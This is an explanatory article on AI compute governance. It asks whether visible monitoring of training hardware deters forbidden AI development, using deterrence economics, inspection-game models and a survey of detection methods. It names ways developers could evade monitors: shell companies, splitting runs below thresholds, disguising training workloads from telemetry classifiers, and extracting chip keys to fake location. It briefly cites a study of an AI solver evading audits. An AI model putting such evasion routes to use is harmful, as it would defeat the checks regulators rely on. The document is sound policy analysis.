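# Deterrence through monitoring in AI governance: whether visible oversight stops malicious development

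## What is the claim that monitoring deters?

Deterrence through monitoring is the idea that developers will not risk building a forbidden artificial intelligence (AI) system if they know that somebody is watching the computing hardware they would need. The system might be forbidden because its developers intend it as a weapon, or because it is large enough to require a permit they do not have. Monitoring means collecting information on who holds AI hardware, where it is and what its users do with it, in order to detect rule-breaking. The overseer is whoever monitors and can respond, such as a regulator, a cloud company acting for one, another state or an international body. Visible oversight is monitoring that developers know about, even if they do not know its details.

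The claim is about malicious development, which means training or modifying an AI system with the intent to cause serious harm or with the knowledge that a rule forbids it. This differs from misuse, in which someone causes harm with a model that others built. A finished model can run on a small amount of hardware, and Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, consider it extremely difficult to find the computers running copies of it. They therefore also want rules on the development stage.

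### Training runs and AI chips

An AI model consists largely of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. To train the model, a computer runs examples through it, measures the error in the output, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. This whole computation is called a training run, and its size is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). "Compute" means the computing power used to train or run AI systems.

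The largest training runs need thousands of chips, partly to finish in a reasonable time. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) gives figures for a projected run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP on Nvidia's H100, an AI chip (a data-centre processor for training and running large models). One H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, or 8.64 × 10^19 a day, so the run takes about 1.47 million chip-days. Finishing within a year would take about 4,000 of these chips at perfect efficiency, and more in practice. Memory is also a constraint, because the weights of a large model do not fit on one chip. Developers divide the weights among many chips, which work on each update together and exchange results over very fast links, so the chips are usually in one building.

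Such buildings are conspicuous. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a 20,000-chip machine at Amazon's cloud division drew more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. Developers accept the expense because larger runs have reliably produced more capable models. The compute used in notable training runs doubled about every six months between 2010 and 2023.

The same paper argues that four properties make compute easier to monitor than the other inputs to AI. Compute is detectable, since a large cluster fills an industrial building and needs permits and a high-capacity power connection. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can cut off another user by disconnecting the chip from the network. It is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed. Finally, few firms supply it. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography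 machines needed for the most advanced chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the large majority of those chips, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors when the paper appeared.

Code and data are harder to hold on to. Once somebody has published an algorithm, others can copy it at almost no cost, and the US government failed in the 1970s when it tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method. The same is true of an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters so that anyone can copy, run and modify it. Sastry and colleagues rate the ingredients, and the finished model, like this:

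| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The ratings are the authors' judgements, and the top score for detectability needs some qualification. Satellite images can show a data centre but not what its chips compute, and most large data centres hold general-purpose machines. Shavit points out that training a model for social benefit and training one for crime require the same chips and differ at most in code and data. Overseers therefore need rules about something they can measure. A common choice is a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or a check applies; a US executive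 order of October 2023 set one at 10^26 operations. Small specialised models fall below any such threshold, but they can also be dangerous.

### The argument step by step

The case for deterrence has five steps:

1. A large training run leaves traces, such as chip purchases, an electricity load, cloud bills and patterns of traffic between chips.
2. An overseer can see those traces and recognise a forbidden run from them.
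3. Developers know this and think it likely that the overseer would notice them.
4. They expect a sanction to follow, meaning any loss that comes after detection, such as a fine, prison, loss of access to chips, or retaliation by another state.
5. They judge that the gain is not worth the risk, and refrain.

Recent assessments are hopeful, with conditions, about the technical questions of whether runs leave traces and whether an overseer can read them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists compute among the most promising ways to verify what leading developers do. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that checking rules on AI in data centres appears possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. One scheme would require new verification hardware in data centres and a special facility that both sides trust. The *International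 AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that today's chips already have much of the necessary functionality, but that nobody has yet proven hardware-based monitoring at scale. More than a year later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) still found that the mechanisms named in policy proposals were largely unexamined as engineering. The second step of the argument is therefore partly a forecast about what monitoring will be able to do.

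The third step is psychological. Developers act on the detection probability they perceive, meaning how likely they think a given violation is to be noticed, rather than on the actual probability. Monitoring that no developer has heard of will therefore deter nobody, however well it works. Overseers' doubts about monitoring can also cause harm. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that agreements between rival states could fail merely because the parties think the chip monitoring is too likely to be subverted. As a last resort, states might then have to switch their chips off and let the rival's inspectors confirm it, which would lose them the economic benefit of running existing models.

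The sanction step depends on politics. Authorities can punish only the violations they know about, but they are not obliged to punish them, and a government may hesitate to penalise a company it regards as a national asset or a state that can retaliate. The last step is again psychological, because it depends on what the developer wants and how much it has to lose. Deterrence by detection occurs when the expectation of being noticed deters the developer much more than the harshness of the penalty does. Monitoring schemes mainly aim for this kind of deterrence, because they directly change the chance of being noticed.

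### Deterrence, detection and denial

Deterrence, detection and denial are easy to confuse in discussions of AI, but speed enforcement shows how they differ. A driver who sees a speed camera and slows down has been deterred, because the possible consequences changed the driver's decision. If the driver speeds past and is photographed, the camera has detected the violation but failed to deter it. A speed limiter in the engine is a form of denial, because it makes speeding impossible whatever the driver decides.

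These effects can occur separately. An empty camera housing deters some drivers without detecting any, while a hidden camera detects speeding without deterring it, at least until drivers learn it is there. The effects can also work together, as when a police patrol detects a speeding car and stops it at the next junction, denying the driver the rest of the trip. Some drivers take a different road and speed there, which is an example of displacement, where the violation moves to another place, method or time.

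Proposals for AI also combine detection with denial. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that cloud companies keep records and verify what customers do, as a "first line of detection". The companies would also act as enforcers by restricting access to computing, which is denial. Sastry and colleagues discuss chips designed to prevent certain workloads from running at all, which they contrast with "merely disincentivizing" them, but they call the technology highly speculative.

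The distinction matters most when somebody points to a clean record. Suppose no criminal gang is known to have trained a large model. An outside observer can't tell whether gangs fear the overseer, lack the money for chips, or have no use for such a model, or whether one of them has trained one unnoticed.

### The deterrent effect in the early proposals

Researchers who first worked out how to monitor compute wrote at length about detection but little about why a developer would refrain from breaking the rules. Shavit describes a scheme in which a "Verifier" checks the training runs of a "Prover". Chips record occasional snapshots of the weights in their memory, and the Prover keeps a transcript of each run that must match the snapshots. Governments track chips through the supply chain so that nobody can stockpile them secretly, and inspectors examine a random sample. Shavit assumes that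 the Prover is a "covert adversary", one that may profit from breaking the rules but will try only if it can still appear compliant.

The term comes from cryptography. *Verifiable Privacy-Preserving Computing* (2023) sets out the usual classes of opponent. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the data it receives. A malicious party may deviate in any way, and a secure protocol has to prevent it from doing damage. A covert party may also deviate in any way, but the protocol need only catch it with a given probability, which is easier to achieve. The paper adds that practitioners assume that the risk of exposure and a financial or reputational penalty are enough to deter cheating. The mathematics therefore gives the probability of detection, but the claim that this deters people is an assumption that needs separate justification.

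The stipulation is reasonable in a design problem because it specifies which opponent the design is meant for, but it leaves out anyone who does not mind exposure. Shavit's inspections would normally uncover a violation after the training run had ended, although an overseer could aim to catch it earlier by setting the detection threshold at a fraction of the forbidden training-run size. Shavit also concedes that once an illicit model exists, its holders can copy the weights undetectably. A developer who cares only about having the model would then lose little if discovered.

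Shavit makes one direct estimate of the deterrent effect. If chips could report their own logs remotely, with safeguards against false reports, this might be enough to "deter most Provers". It might not restrain well-resourced ones, because an opponent with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its protections. Shavit therefore proposes inspecting chips in person, since most such attacks leave damage that is nearly impossible to hide. Shavit gives no data for the claim about "most Provers". It reads as an informed guess, and much of the case for visible oversight depends on whether it is right.

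Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, make a case for monitoring that would hold even if it deterred nobody. Their scheme, borrowed from banking, requires sellers of compute to identify their customers and report suspicious cases. They defend it mainly as a way for the government to learn early of sudden advances in AI and who was behind them, and to close a gap through which Chinese firms rented chips that export controls kept them from buying. The penalties they discuss fall mostly on cloud companies that neglect the checks. They expect developers with bad intentions to evade the checks by using shell companies or splitting a project into parts below the threshold.

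Sastry and colleagues mention deterrence when they introduce enforcement, as something civil or criminal penalties might achieve. They caution that reliably deterring misuse or negligence could one day take very large resources. A later proposal, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), describes violators who were not deterred. They might do forbidden research on secret clusters, then move to the large monitored ones for training because that is where the compute is. A review of training runs there could expose them. The proposal relies on catching these violators, which is more modest than claiming that they would never try.

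### Four kinds of actor

Shavit expects that criminals, negligent companies and rival governments may break the rules, "especially if they believe their rule-violations will go unnoticed". Egan and Heim also worry that AI could encourage malicious actors to pursue biological weapons. These four kinds of actor differ in what they want and in what an overseer can take from them.

Firms that cut corners want profit or a lead over competitors. Such a firm would typically skip a safety test or leave a training run unreported, under pressure from a rival that seems about to do the same. The covert-adversary assumption fits these firms best because they have offices, staff and investors, and they need next year's chips, so a sanction can hurt them badly.

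Criminals who want money also weigh risk against return, but they have already accepted some risk of prison and are harder to find. Shavit's example is a gang that uses a heavily trained model to find and exploit software flaws for ransom. Such a gang has other ways to make money, including misusing a model that someone else trained, so displacement is a serious possibility.

The threat of later punishment may do little to deter groups that want to cause mass harm, because their members may expect to die or to be celebrated for the act. They still have a reason to hide until they have finished, and monitoring might push them towards quieter methods. An overseer has to rely mostly on denial against such groups, which means stopping the project in time or keeping the hardware out of reach.

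No court can reliably enforce a judgment against a state, so any sanction has to come from other states. States can also build their own data centres, use professional hackers to attack the monitoring equipment, and order several companies to pool their chips so that each contributes only an inconspicuous share. Yet states sometimes accept close observation when they gain from it. Shavit notes that Russia allowed random American inspections of its missiles under the START arms-control treaties in return for certainty that the United States was keeping to the same limits.

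## When does knowing you are watched change what you do?

In deterrence theory, firms, criminals, states and groups that want mass harm differ only in how likely punishment must be before they refrain. The theory goes back to 1764, when the Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria argued that people fear a moderate punishment they are sure to receive more than a terrible one they hope to escape. In 1789 the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham added that a punishment must outweigh the gain from the offence, and that lawmakers should make it heavier where it is less certain.

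Economists returned to the subject in the 1960s. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, a reprint of a 1968 essay) treats crime as a choice like any other. A person offends if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. The theory doesn't need to assume that offenders have unusual motives, since they may want the same things as everybody else but stand to gain and lose different amounts. It predicts that better-paid lawful work reduces offending, as does a higher chance of conviction or a harsher sentence.

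### The deterrence condition

Suppose a developer gains B if it breaks a rule and escapes, loses L if the overseer punishes it, and neither gains nor loses by complying. If p is the chance of punishment, the violation is worth on average

(1 − p) × B − p × L

The developer refrains when this is less than zero, which happens when

p > B / (B + L)

The units are arbitrary, because only the ratio of gain to loss matters. With a gain of 100 in every case, the condition gives very different answers for different actors:

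| Actor | Gain (B) | Loss (L) | Chance of punishment needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm with investors and chip orders to protect | 100 | 400 | Above 20% |
| Gang with little to lose | 100 | 10 | Above 91% |
| Group with nothing it values losing | 100 | 0 | Nothing short of certainty |

The formula assumes that punishment takes away the gain. In Becker's own version, the offender keeps the proceeds and pays the penalty out of them, so the condition becomes the stricter p > B/L. The firm's threshold rises only from 20% to 25%, but even certain punishment would not deter the gang, which would lose only 10 of the 100 it gained. This version fits an illicit AI model whose holders have already copied the weights, which Shavit concedes they could do undetectably. An overseer that can interrupt a training run therefore deters more actors than one that discovers the run afterwards, even if both impose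 the same sanction.

False alarms also raise the threshold. If the overseer punishes compliant developers with probability q, a developer who obeys the rule still loses q × L on average, and the condition becomes p > (B + qL)/(B + L). For the firm, a 10% chance of wrongful punishment raises the threshold from 20% to 28%. Becker also lists the frequency of nuisance arrests as an influence on offending.

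The chance of punishment is the chance that the overseer detects a violation multiplied by the chance that it then responds. If those are 50% and 20%, the chance of punishment is 10%, which is half the 20% at which the firm is indifferent between violating and complying. Better monitoring alone could not deter the firm, because even perfect detection would only raise the chance of punishment to 20%. With detection at 50%, the overseer would have to respond to more than 40% of the violations it detects. What follows detection is an old worry in arms control, where the violator is a state and the response is a political decision.

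### Trading certainty for severity

Under this condition, a government can deter someone by raising either the chance of punishment or the loss it imposes. Becker observes that raising the loss is usually cheaper. Catching more offenders takes police, judges and equipment, whereas a larger fine costs society almost nothing because the money only changes hands. If offenders were indifferent to risk, a government could save money by catching very few of them and punishing those few very heavily. Becker suggests that such savings help explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined severe sentences with low conviction rates. His aim is to minimise the total cost of crime and of fighting it, so some crime remains at the optimum (Fleury 2019, *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*).

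An AI overseer could not rely much on this substitution, because a fine cannot take more than the offender has. A fine of 4,000 deters a gang with assets of 10 no more than a fine of 10 would, and authorities may hesitate to ruin a company over a paperwork offence. Tolerating a few violations is also less attractive if one of them could cause a catastrophe, although the same framework can represent this by assigning that violation an enormous harm.

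Becker also reports a common belief among people with experience of the courts that, for deterrence, certainty of detection is "far more important than severity of punishment," as one British judge put it. In Becker's model, this is true only of offenders who like risk. Doubling the chance of a fine raises the expected payment as much as doubling the fine, so someone indifferent to risk would respond equally to both.

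However, certainty has a further advantage when punishment also removes the gain. Suppose the firm faces a 10% chance of punishment, so that the violation is worth 90 − 40 = 50 on average. Doubling the loss from punishment to 800 reduces this to 10, so the firm still violates. Doubling the chance to 20% instead reduces it to zero, because the firm also becomes more likely to forfeit the gain of 100. Overseers therefore have a reason to prefer certainty whatever the firm's attitude to risk.

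### The inspection game

The calculation so far treats the chance of punishment as fixed, but police have reason to patrol more when drivers speed and less when they don't. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, calls treating that chance as fixed the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", after the castaway who behaved as if he were alone until he found a footprint. Game theorists study such situations as inspection games. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, trace the field to work on arms control in the 1960s and describe later uses in auditing and environmental surveillance.

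In a small example of the game, an overseer decides each month whether to inspect the firm from the table above, and the firm decides whether to violate without knowing the overseer's choice. An inspection costs the overseer 10, and a missed violation costs it 100. If the firm violates and is inspected, it is always punished. Neither side can settle on one action. If the overseer always inspected, the firm would comply, and the overseer could save money by not inspecting. If the overseer never inspected, the firm would violate, and inspections would become worthwhile again.

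In the only stable outcome, the overseer and the firm both act unpredictably, each at a rate that gives the other no reason to change. The overseer inspects in 20% of months, which is the firm's deterrence threshold. The firm breaks the rules in 10% of months, because at that rate the overseer loses an average of 10 a month by not inspecting, the same as an inspection costs.

Suppose a legislature raises the firm's loss from 400 to 900. The firm's threshold falls to 100/1,000, or 10%, and the overseer inspects half as often. The firm still violates in 10% of months, because that rate depends only on the overseer's costs, which have not changed. Tsebelis proves more generally that, at equilibrium, a heavier penalty reduces how often the law is enforced but not how often it is violated. Violations may fall at first, but the overseer then notices and inspects less, and violations return to their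 earlier rate. The same happens if the government instead rewards lawful behaviour, as it would by giving compliant AI developers better access to chips.

Violations do fall in this model if inspections cost less or the overseer loses more from a missed violation. The firm would violate in only 5% of months if an inspection cost 5 instead of 10, or if the overseer's loss were 200 instead of 100. Cheap remote checks on chips might therefore achieve more than heavier fines. If the overseer put its loss at 10,000, the violation rate would be 0.1%. However, only the overseer's own loss counts here, and an agency may give more weight to the monthly expense of inspections than to a disaster that has never happened.

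The paradox is controversial. In *Crime and Punishment*, Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis (1990) debated whether a single encounter between two players is an adequate model. Bianco wanted a repeated game, and Ordeshook objected to having only two players. Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, obtained the same result when each side was unsure of the other's preferences and when the players had more options, but also compared it with models that reach different conclusions. The result depends on the overseer being free to adjust its effort. An agency with a fixed inspection budget or a legally required inspection schedule would not respond to heavier penalties with the drop in inspections that the model predicts, so the penalties could reduce violations.

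*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same structure to AI training. It models one AI system that solves problems and another that may audit the answers at a cost. In this model's equilibrium, too, a heavier penalty for the solver reduces auditing and does not change how often the solver behaves well. The paper's remedy is to keep changing the rewards during training, which reduced false answers on programming tasks by up to 52%. The experiment shows that the logic does not depend on human psychology, but it concerns how to train a model and is not evidence about developers' fear of regulators.

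### Why a public commitment helps

The overseer in the example does badly because the firm knows the overseer will relax once violations become rare. Suppose the overseer could instead publicly commit to inspecting in 21% of months, whatever the firm does. The firm's best response would then be to comply every month. The overseer's average cost would fall from 10 to 2.1, all of it spent on inspections. Violations would fall from 10% to zero, even though the inspection rate would barely change.

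Game theorists use the term "inspector leadership" for cases where the overseer announces its inspection rate in advance. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) shows that the overseer can change the other side's behaviour by announcing the same rate it would use in the ordinary game, or one slightly higher. This is the strongest theoretical case for visible oversight. A secret inspection rate of 21% would not have this effect unless the firm guessed it correctly.

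This result holds only if the overseer can commit to the inspection odds it announces. As von Stengel notes, an overseer facing a fully compliant developer would otherwise prefer not to inspect, and a developer that expects this will not believe the announcement. Von Stengel imagines a "roulette wheel" that determines in each period whether an inspection takes place, with odds the other side can verify. In practice, a legislature could set a minimum inspection rate and the agency could publish how many inspections it carried out. The overseer announces the odds but not the dates, so oversight can be visible while individual inspections still come as a surprise. This does not settle how much else the overseer should reveal about its methods.

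The overseer must also commit to finding and punishing violations. If an inspection finds only half of violations, the firm complies only when the overseer inspects in more than 40% of months. If the authorities also punish only a fifth of the violations they find, a violation has only a 10% chance of being punished after an inspection, so even monthly inspections would not deter the firm.

A limited number of inspections creates a different problem, because a developer can count the inspector's visits. Von Stengel analyses an overseer with fewer inspections than periods. In the simplest case, the overseer has one inspection for two months, and the firm wants to violate once, gaining 100 if it escapes inspection and losing 400 if it is caught. The overseer's best plan is to inspect in the first month with probability 1/6 and otherwise in the second. A violation in the first month is then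 worth (5/6) × 100 − (1/6) × 400, or about 17. Waiting is worth the same, because there is a 1/6 chance that the inspection is used in the first month and the firm can violate safely in the second. If the overseer is bound to its plan, the firm complies while an inspection remains and violates as soon as none does. An overseer should therefore avoid letting the developer see that its inspections have run out.

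Von Stengel also has a more encouraging result, for a game with several violations of unequal value, such as thefts of nuclear material in which the last theft completes a bomb. If the penalty for each violation is proportional to its value, the best inspection rate does not depend on how many violations the overseer has already missed. The overseer can therefore set the rate without knowing whether a secret project is already under way. Proportional penalties may be hard to impose for AI, where the final step could be worth far more than any penalty.

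Real inspections also produce false alarms. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) includes them in a model where the inspector announces its procedures in advance, and finds that the other side still complies under reasonable assumptions. This leadership model also fits what inspectors see better than the game without commitment, in which every player violates some of the time. *Inspector Leadership* (Avenhaus and Canty, 1996) notes that in practice the vast majority of inspected parties behave legally. This doesn't prove that announcements deter violations, since many of those parties may never have wanted to violate.

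### Evidence on certainty and severity

Criminologists and economists have tested these ideas mainly on ordinary crime. Becker cites early work by Smigel and Ehrlich comparing rates of seven serious crimes across American states. Crime was lower where conviction was more likely and where punishment was heavier, and the likelihood of conviction usually had the larger effect. Wolpin later found the same two relationships in England and Wales from 1894 to 1967. In 1978, a panel of the US National Research Council cautiously concluded that the evidence pointed more towards a deterrent effect than towards none.

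Comparisons of this kind are weak evidence that a higher chance of conviction reduces crime. The same correlation can arise because a wave of crime overwhelms the police and so lowers the chance of conviction. Researchers also compute the chance of conviction by dividing convictions by recorded offences, so a state that records its offences more thoroughly than another will appear to have both more crime and a lower chance of conviction, even if nothing else differs.

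Later researchers relied more on experiments and on sudden changes in policing. Daniel Nagin's 2013 review concluded that the certainty of being caught deters crime more effectively than the severity of the punishment. The evidence is strongest for the risk of arrest, and much weaker for the chances of conviction and imprisonment after an arrest. In 2017, Aaron Chalfin and Justin McCrary similarly found better evidence that the number and deployment of police affect crime than that longer sentences do.

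Severe sentences can also backfire. According to the Population Studies Center's *Mueller-Smith's work contradicts Becker's theory* (2015), the economist Michael Mueller-Smith found that long prison terms often turn prisoners into career criminals. The title is too strong, because his finding is about how prison affects prisoners, while Becker's argument is about how the threat of punishment affects everybody else. The finding also has little bearing on companies, which authorities punish with fines and lost licences.

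For street crime, the evidence supports fairly well the view that certainty of punishment deters more than severity, but this may not hold for AI. A street offender may decide in seconds and give little thought to a prison sentence years away. A company planning a large training run has months to deliberate and lawyers to consult, so severity may matter more to it. Studies of inspections in other industries offer a closer comparison.

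### Perceived and actual risk

In every formula above, the developer's behaviour depends on its own estimate of p, the chance of punishment. Suppose a firm violates the rules whenever it believes this chance is below 20%. If the true chance is 30% but the firm believes it is 15%, the overseer fails to deter the violation, even though it has a good chance of catching it. If the true chance is 5% but the firm believes it is 25%, the firm complies because it overestimates the risk.

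Ordinary people appear to estimate their risk of punishment poorly. Gary Kleck and colleagues surveyed residents of 54 large American counties in 2005 and found almost no relation between the punishment risks people perceived and the actual ones. If the same held for AI developers, an overseer could improve its monitoring for years without changing their behaviour. But there are far fewer developers, and they deal with their overseer directly, so they have a better chance than the general public of learning the true risk. This is another reason to publish inspection rates and results.

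Monitoring can fail to deter a developer who underestimates the risk of being caught, even if developers' estimates are accurate on average. Suppose ten firms would each comply if they thought the risk was at least 20%. The true risk is 30%, and their estimates range from 15% to 45%. Most of them comply, but the one that estimates 15% goes ahead. The overseer has to worry about the most optimistic developer, whose estimate may be far below the average. Overconfidence makes this worse, because people who think they are cleverer than the inspectors are also the most likely to break the rules.

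Expectations can also spread between actors. Tabarrok (1997), in *Crime Waves and Revolutions*, studies situations where the chance of punishment falls as more people take part, as in a riot. AI oversight could have the same property if investigators are few. Suppose an agency can pursue ten cases a year. With 40 violators, each faces a 25% chance of punishment, and firms that a 20% chance would deter would rather stop. With 60 violators, the chance falls to about 17%, and other firms have reason to join them. The same agency can therefore face either widespread compliance or widespread violation, depending on what developers expect of each other. Tabarrok also discusses an earlier model by Sah, in which people have to estimate the probability of punishment. If developers estimate it from what happens to their competitors, one conspicuous violation that goes unpunished could weaken deterrence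 more than many quiet ones.

### Actors who do not fit the model

Becker's approach does not require perfect knowledge or rapid calculation, and Tsebelis argues that people could reach the equilibrium by trial and error, repeating whatever paid off before. Drivers can learn this way because they make the same trip every day, but a developer might attempt a forbidden training run only once. Without experience of the risk, developers would have to rely on rumour, legal advice and their own confidence.

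Ideology changes the values that go into the formula. If a group values its project at 10,000, a loss of 400 deters it only when the chance of punishment is above 96%. If its members regard punishment as martyrdom, the loss L may be negative, and a higher chance of punishment then makes the project more attractive to them. A high chance that the overseer will stop the project before it succeeds may still deter such a group.

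An organisation and the people in it have different gains and losses. The firm may stand to lose 400, but the manager who approves the training run might gain a promotion worth 10 and risk a personal loss of 1, if shareholders pay the fine and the manager has changed jobs by then. The manager's threshold is then 91%, while the firm's is 20%. An overseer could correct this by making named executives personally liable. Differing interests can also help the overseer, since a secret project needs many employees, and an engineer who gains nothing from it has little reason to keep quiet.

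The basic condition assumes that a developer who complies ends up no worse off than before, but a government in a race may expect to fall behind a rival if it complies. Suppose a state would gain 100 from a forbidden system and lose 200 if it held back and its rival did not. Having the system is then worth 300 more to the state than lacking it. If detection would end the project, a sanction of 400 deters the state only when the chance of punishment exceeds 300/700, or about 43%. If the state could keep the system after detection, the threshold rises to 300/400, or 75%. If the loss from falling behind were 300 or more, even a certain sanction of 400 would not be enough unless the overseer could also stop the project.

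If monitoring covers both rivals, a state that can see the other complying has less reason to fear falling behind. If that fear disappears entirely, the state's threshold returns to the firm's 20% or 25%. Russia accepted American missile inspections in return for certainty about American missiles, which fits this pattern. For states, evidence about a rival may therefore do as much to prevent violations as the threat of being caught.

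## How likely is a forbidden training run to be noticed?

Laws on large training runs rely on developers to report their own compute. Ansari examined the rules in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that none had an independent technical way to check these reports. There is therefore no track record from which to calculate the probability of detection, and any estimate has to start from the methods an overseer could use. Ansari rates these methods as currently deployable, near-term (needing engineering but no new research), requiring research and development, or speculative. "Currently deployable" means that working systems or prototypes exist, not that any overseer uses them to look for forbidden training runs.

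### Cloud records and customer checks

Cloud companies' billing and fraud-detection systems already log much of what an overseer would want to know about a rented training run, including which chips a customer rented, for how long, and how much power and network capacity the chips used. Ansari rates these records as deployable now. A run of 10^25 operations takes about 116,000 chip-days on H100s even at perfect efficiency, so it produces a large bill. Egan and Heim suggest that companies add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data.

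These records cover only rented chips, and each company sees only its own customers. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, explains that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their AI chips. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory belong to companies that own enormous numbers of chips, so Google and Meta would be keeping records on themselves.

Know-your-customer checks add information about who owns and runs the customer and what it says the compute is for. Ansari rates them as near-term, because a single company could easily carry them out but coordination between companies is harder. They establish a customer's identity better than its purpose, because the customer reports its own purpose.

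### Chip telemetry

A bill shows how many chips a customer used, but not whether the customer used them to train a model. Telemetry, the physical readings that a chip reports about itself, can help show this. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) built a classifier that uses nine such readings, taken once a second, including power draw, temperature and memory use. They tested it on 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip. Of these, 867 were training runs, and the rest used finished models or did unrelated work such as physics simulations and cryptocurrency mining.

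The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It recognised 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work as training. Training is recognisable because it uses roughly three times as much energy as running the model on the same text. Both require calculating the output, but training also requires calculating how to adjust the weights, which takes about twice as much arithmetic.

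Some developers will try to avoid detection, and the classifier is less accurate when they do. It caught only 43–87% of the hardest disguised workloads when it had not been trained on that type of disguise. It did much better on disguised training that used several chips, detecting at least 99.6%. This is encouraging, because large runs need many chips. However, the largest machine in the tests had eight chips, and all the experiments together used only about 117 chip-hours.

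The results also depend on the chip's owner being unable to falsify the readings, which would require additional hardware protection. Even then, the classifier only separates training from other work, so it would flag permitted training too. It would raise constant alerts in a laboratory that trains models every day, and would be most useful in a data centre whose owner has declared that no training happens there.

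### Registries and location checks

A chip registry would give each AI chip a unique identity and record its owner from the factory until its destruction. Shavit proposes a chain of custody in which the last recorded holder is responsible for any chip that goes missing. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could make suitable chips, so an overseer could count new chips there. Ansari considers such a registry near-term. It would not automatically cover chips already sold, and governments may be unable to locate many of them.

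Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, favour tracking chips over searching for secret data centres. The chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor, while a covert building may be hard to find and several data centres can increasingly train one model together.

An overseer could check a chip's location by measuring signal delay. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a key that only it holds and sends it back. The signature proves which chip replied, and the random number prevents the chip from preparing the reply in advance. The server measures how long the exchange takes. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, and the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. Replies to several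 servers narrow the area further.

Delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer, so a fast reply is strong evidence that a chip is in a region. A slow reply may only mean that the network was busy. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years. Scher and Thiergart consider the secret key the weak point, because anybody who extracted it could answer from elsewhere. Even a perfect location check would not reveal what the chip is computing.

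### Inspections, satellites and power use

Physical inspection needs no new technology. Inspectors can visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately if the owners granted access, and Ansari also rates it as currently deployable. But inspections take a lot of labour and give only occasional views. An inspector can confirm that 10,000 chips are present, but cannot tell what they computed last month unless there is a record.

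Satellites can observe sites that inspectors may not enter. Jacobs's *A new map reveals the true scale of America's AI data center* describes how Epoch AI combines building permits with satellite pictures of cooling equipment. Epoch estimates a site's power use from the number and size of its fans, but the estimate can be wrong by a factor of two. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. That share is not the chance that a secret site would be discovered. Epoch is still adding sites and relies on public information, so a government could probably find more, but a builder who wanted secrecy would also leave less to find.

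Ansari rates power monitoring as ready to use for finding large computing sites, but not yet for identifying AI training. Climate models and other heavy calculations also draw steady power, and Ansari found no published study of how often power readings would raise false alarms. A forbidden run could also be a small part of a site's load. At perfect efficiency, a 30-day run of 10^25 operations would need about 3,860 H100s. If they used as much power per chip as the 20,000-chip Amazon machine, they would draw about 5 megawatts, compared with roughly 691 megawatts for Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio.

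### Whistleblowers and intelligence

A large training run also needs engineers, managers and technicians, any of whom might talk. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence gathering by national agencies. All three have precedents and require no new hardware. They can reveal things that chips do not record, such as why managers approved a project.

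It is unclear how well whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence gathering would work. According to Baker and colleagues, whistleblowing depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are, while interviews depend on how well those people can lie. Suppose each employee has a 1% chance of reporting a forbidden project, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is 87% with 200 employees, but 18% with 20. A government that chose its staff for loyalty could reduce both figures. Intelligence agencies can work without the other side's consent, but they may be unable to show their evidence to third parties, which makes it harder to agree on a response.

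### Shavit's sampling scheme

Inspectors could learn much more from each visit if the chips kept records. In Shavit's scheme, any chip from a forbidden run would probably hold a weight snapshot, saved at a random time, so the overseer needs to check only a sample of chips. The number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period is

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − r)] × (Tm / T)

where

r = [H / (a × T × C)] × (1 − e^(−f × Tm))

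The symbols have these meanings:

- p is the detection probability the overseer wants.
- H is the compute threshold in operations.
- a is the number of operations one chip performs in a day.
- C is the number of chips the developer owns.
- T is the length of the run in days.
- Tm is the length of the monitoring period in days.
- f is the average number of snapshots a chip saves in a day.

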